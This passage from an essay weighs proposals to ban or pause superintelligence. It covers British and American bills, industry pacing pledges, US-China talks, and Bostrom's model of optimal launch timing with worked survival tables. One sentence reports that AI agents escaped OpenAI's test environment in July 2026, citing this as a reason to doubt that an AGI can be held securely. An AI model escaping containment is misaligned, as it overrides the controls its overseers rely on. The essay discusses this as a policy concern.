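Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. They also want Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill, but Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the next debate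 for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law. This one would also not cover research conducted wholly in California or China.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Their ban would be permanent, whereas the phased plans allow for a different decision later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would also pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train or fine-tune these models, or release any that weren't already out. The rule would make it illegal for developers to modify even GPT-4, which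 dates from 2023.

According to The Standard, the House bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matched people would be AGI, so the summary's wording would permanently close both of Aguirre's gates.

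ControlAI's American draft is narrower. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says the draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. He also proposes fewer international institutions than *A Narrow Path* did. Instead of a "global regulator", he now wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. The coalition may be easier to start, but countries outside it would have less reason to trust it than an inspectorate they had helped create.

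The White House has moved in a different direction. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the model's terms, the accord adds some inspection but no legal penalty. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, but ControlAI's whole first phase depends on licences.

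### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

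Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't take major military action autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

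These steps are useful because an alert channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But none of them limits how capable AI may become or lets either side count the other's chips, which is where Plan A begins. The Shenzhen agreement also conflicts with Plan A's handover of weapons to AIs in 2040.

On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The model predicts this from a leader who expects to win and considers the danger small. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but he has also promoted open-source AI as a way for developing countries to catch up. Widely available weights would make a later pause harder to enforce.

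### What could the new Congress pass?

Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

If every Democrat supported a ban, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a strong one would struggle to get the 67 needed to override a veto at current levels of concern.

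He expects more support for requiring companies to protect their model weights, tightening controls on chip exports and protecting whistleblowers. Congress could attach some of these measures to bills that fund the government, which a president finds hard to veto. It could also make company employees testify under oath about their training runs and safety tests. These measures would make a later pause easier to enforce, but they would not start one.

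Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to "keep AI safety rules even if it slows down development". He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These answers show broad support for caution, but people who want to keep safety rules may not want to ban anything. Wiblin's wording of the findings also doesn't show what Americans would accept if China carried on.

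### Prohibition or pacing?

Many AI executives now say they want to go more slowly. *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Amodei argues companies should pace the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and safeguards can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have supported him. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for the rest.

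Miotti goes too far when he replies that slowing down would "do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If alignment researchers need six more years and pacing gives them five instead of two, they have a better chance. But he is right that a slower race still ends in superintelligence unless somebody has the authority to stop it. Companies that only promise to go slowly can also speed up again when a rival gets close.

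The two sides disagree most about what should happen when the evidence is unclear, which would be often, because current tests measure dangerous abilities poorly. A prohibition would require developers to wait until they could show that superintelligence was safe, whereas Amodei's approach would normally let them continue, more slowly, while evaluators looked for problems.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes preparing first and slowing down only if certain warning signs appear. Its proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the ability to pace automated AI research. IFP wants experts to set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move its chips and staff to other work.

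Suppose the threshold is an AI that redesigns its own training without a person reviewing the changes. A company whose AI reached that threshold might instead use its chips to run existing models for hospitals or to test new models for hidden goals. The institute says AI could still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today. Miotti probably wouldn't call that slowing down.

Preparation is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because better security and inspection would also help with ordinary misuse. It avoids stopping useful work because of a forecast, too. The institute notes that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggested one.

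The institute cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI to do all AI research by 2028, and Wiblin thinks it could happen in 2027. If they are right, and robust controls on chips take as long as the MIRI researchers expect, the tools for pacing might not be ready until after companies need them. A government that took these estimates seriously would want legal authority to stop the riskiest research now, using whatever inspection it could manage while engineers developed better methods.

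A shock could also push governments to decide before the preparation is finished. Wiblin expects that after a worse incident than last summer's attack on Hugging Face, politicians would rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence" because it is easy to explain. He wants people to draft good legislation in advance, because otherwise angry legislators who know little about AI might write a ban in a few weeks, with no workable definition and no way to end it.

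### What if runaway superintelligence is a myth?

Some sceptics think there is nothing to ban. In a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, a writer with decades of experience in computing argues that intelligence is a collection of different skills and can't be placed on a single scale. The writer also points out that programs have been writing other programs since the early days of computing, and sees AI that writes code as the latest step. The writer expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly every process does.

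The objection about scales is a good criticism of laws that forbid AI from "surpassing human intelligence". It is a much weaker criticism of the British draft, whose test is whether an AI could defeat the police or the army, because nobody needs a general measure of intelligence to see that such an AI would be dangerous.

Self-improvement would probably level off, but it might do so far above human ability, as chess programs did. The comparison with older programming tools is also incomplete, because a compiler translates instructions a person has written, whereas companies now want AI to decide which experiments to run. Still, the sceptics may be right that progress will be slow, especially in research that needs judgement.

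If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it alone forbids nothing that anyone could build. The burden comes from the rules meant to stop developers from getting close to it, such as a limit of 10^25 FLOP or a law making it a crime to automate research. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case against those rules than against the ban itself.

Another group accepts that the danger may be real but fears that a pause would help America's rivals. If America stopped and China didn't, America would get the worst outcome in the table. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead first, through tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, to gain time and bargaining power. That could make China more willing to negotiate. But a longer lead would also make racing more attractive to Washington, which might then use its advantage to win the race instead of negotiating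 a treaty.

A pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a new company couldn't train a model above 10^25 FLOP during the pause, while established companies could apparently go on selling the larger models they had already released. Fist and colleagues would reject any policy that systematically disadvantages more cautious developers or that could easily concentrate power in a few companies. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring established companies to license their released models to competitors at a regulated price, but those companies would then have another reason to oppose the pause.

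## What does waiting cost, and how long is worth waiting?

Even if every government respected a pause, many people might die whom a safe superintelligence could have saved by curing their diseases or reversing ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during the 20 years for which *A Narrow Path* proposes to prevent superintelligence.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) turns this objection into a mathematical model. He still considers superintelligence very risky, as he did in his 2014 book, but he compares building it to dangerous surgery for someone with a fatal heart condition. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though each month brings some chance of dying first.

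### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only people alive now and asks what would give them the most years of life. He first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. After a safe launch, he assumes everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, their life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If medicine developed with superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

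That is an argument against a permanent ban. The phased plans mostly postpone the decision, so Bostrom's second model is more relevant to them. In it, safety research steadily reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a safe launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

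Suppose the risk starts at 50%, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait under Bostrom's formula is 9.4 years. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is gone by then. If it removes only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because more people would die during the delay than the research would save.

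Bostrom says that further refinements don't overturn the overall pattern, which is true when safety research is fast. If research halves a 50% risk every year, the best wait stays between three and four years in all his main versions. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait depends heavily on the refinements. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay raises it from zero to 29 years. Also assuming that life after a safe launch is twice as good brings it back to zero, and then adding a typical aversion to risk raises it to 4.4 years.

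### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away, today's risk is 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

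This advice conflicts with *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI draft, which would both stop before AGI, and is closer to the later pause that MacAskill favours. It depends heavily on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. It also depends on whether researchers can hold an AGI securely while they study it. MIRI wants to stop earlier because it doubts they can, and the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are a reason to take that doubt seriously.

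### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows where such answers come from. Its numbers are illustrative. Launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Each year 0.8% of people die, and a safe launch ends those deaths. If people wait t years, the chance that someone alive today survives is:

0.992^t × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8^t)

The first part is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well.

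| Years of waiting | Chance of living until launch | Risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 16% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 8.2% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 3.4% | 90.6% |
| 12 | 90.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 0.2% | 85.0% |

In the first year, research removes four percentage points of risk while 0.8% of people die, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. By the ninth year, research removes only about 0.7 points, and further waiting lowers the chance of survival. Still, waiting past that point is a fairly small mistake here, since people would have been better off launching at the start only if the wait exceeded about 28 years.

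The pace of research changes the answer a great deal:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Survival after the best wait | Survival after 10 years | Survival after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 95.6% | 92.3% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 8 years | 90.6% | 90.3% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 10 years | 85.8% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 5% | 8 years | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| 3% | None | 80.0% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

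The death rate matters almost as much. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year would cut the best wait in the first example from eight years to about three. At that rate, if research removed 10% of the risk each year, the best wait would fall from ten years to about four months.

Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. That gives the right average but puts too many deaths in the first few years. The current 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate for people alive today will rise as they get older, but not to 2.5% within a few years. Bostrom's model therefore makes short waits look about three times as deadly as they are, and his case for moving quickly is weaker than it appears from his tables.

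The best wait also differs from person to person. With the original numbers, someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 80-year-old, should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 0.1% chance should want to wait 17 years. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should wait less.

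### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) reached nearly the opposite conclusion when he counted everyone who might ever live. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because delay loses far less of the future than extinction does.

On this view, the main reason to limit the wait is the danger from other sources, such as engineered pandemics, which superintelligence might help prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and to increase it otherwise.

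In the worked example, the best wait is longer for someone who counts future generations as well as existing people. Replacing the 0.8% of people who die each year with an assumed 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity raises the best wait from eight years to 17. If research removes only 3% of the AI risk each year, the same change raises it from zero to 60 years. Slow research therefore favors an early launch if only existing people count, but a wait of decades if their descendants count too.

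In Bostrom's newer model, a 20% chance of killing everyone is also equivalent to killing a fifth of humanity for certain. Most people would call killing a fifth of humanity an atrocity, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the 20% chance of killing everyone is worse, because it might leave nobody to have descendants. I think this is a decisive objection to using the model by itself to set policy. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

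People disagree about how much the future matters to most of us. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on very slim hopes of immortality. Another participant replied that people mostly care about themselves and their living relatives, and cited a survey whose respondents didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom answered that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more complex moral view.

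Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence launch. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes that risk. He may be wrong about what most people would choose, but even if Bostrom's model is right, the question of who may accept such a risk for everyone else remains.

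Bounded AI could also reduce the number of people who die during the wait. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident of an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But a superintelligence's treatments might need trials too, yet his model assumes that deaths fall as soon as the superintelligence launches.

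### What could a pause make worse?

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI might make all the postponed progress at once when the pause ended. People would then have less chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems first.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose that each year the computing power available for training doubles and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective. After a three-year ban on large training runs alone, a developer could immediately use the equivalent of 6³, or 216, times as much computation as before. If the ban had also stopped research on algorithms, the factor would be 8. If it had stopped the growth in chips as well, there would be no jump. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research and chips would therefore reduce the jump.

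AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether a company that resumed training would catch up with where it would have been or continue from where it stopped at its old pace. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds that catching up after an interruption has been uncommon, with land speed records a partial exception. But companies would keep buying AI chips during many kinds of pause in order to run existing models, so AI might not follow this pattern. Governments could slow any catch-up by raising the limit in small steps, as Plan A would from 2040, but that works only if the pause ends by agreement rather than collapsing.

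Careful developers could also lose their lead. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to pause, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, too short for most of the waits in the example. A pause imposed by one government could last longer, though it might move the work abroad or, if it exempted national security, into the military. A well-enforced international pause avoids most of these problems but needs inspectors with much more power.

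The power to enforce a pause might persist after the danger had passed. Bostrom worries that the enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same.

Nuclear inspections have lasted for decades without producing a world dictatorship, and inspecting large data centres need not be more intrusive. The comparison gets weaker as compute caps become less effective and dangerous training becomes possible on ordinary computers.

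Expiry dates would help keep a pause from becoming permanent, but governments often renew temporary powers. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979. It lapses each year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended it every year since. A treaty could require every member to approve each extension. That would make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also let one government end the pause too early.

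### Comparing the proposed lengths

| Proposal | Length of wait | Assumption about safety research |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | People need time to build a new science of intelligence |
| Plan A | About a decade | AIs can do most of the work, much faster than people |
| MIRI draft and Aguirre's caps | Until conditions are met | The pace is unknown, but people will recognise success |
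| Bostrom's late pause | Usually months to a few years after AGI | Progress is fastest once AGI is available to study |

In the worked example, a ten-year wait gives existing people a better chance than launching now if research removes at least 4% of the remaining risk each year. A 20-year wait requires about 6%. *A Narrow Path* therefore needs steady but not necessarily fast research, and its 20-year wait would be hard to justify to existing people if the work stalled. Plan A aims for something closer to the 50% row, where most of the benefit comes in the first four years and the rest of the decade is a safety margin. Progress might be much slower if people can't assess the AIs' research quickly enough.

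Someone who thinks the risk is much higher should wait longer. If launching now had a 95% chance of killing everyone and research removed 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be 38 years, even counting only people alive today. This helps explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who consider disaster almost certain, want a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

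If the pause ends when conditions are met, no one has to guess the pace of research in advance. Bostrom's model supports this approach. In one scenario, adding safety tests lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, with slightly more risk. Decision-makers do better on average because they can launch sooner when the tests go well and wait longer when they don't.

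However, the tests have to be good enough. Those in Bostrom's model can identify a terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In the worked example, that is the difference between waiting about five more years and waiting eight.
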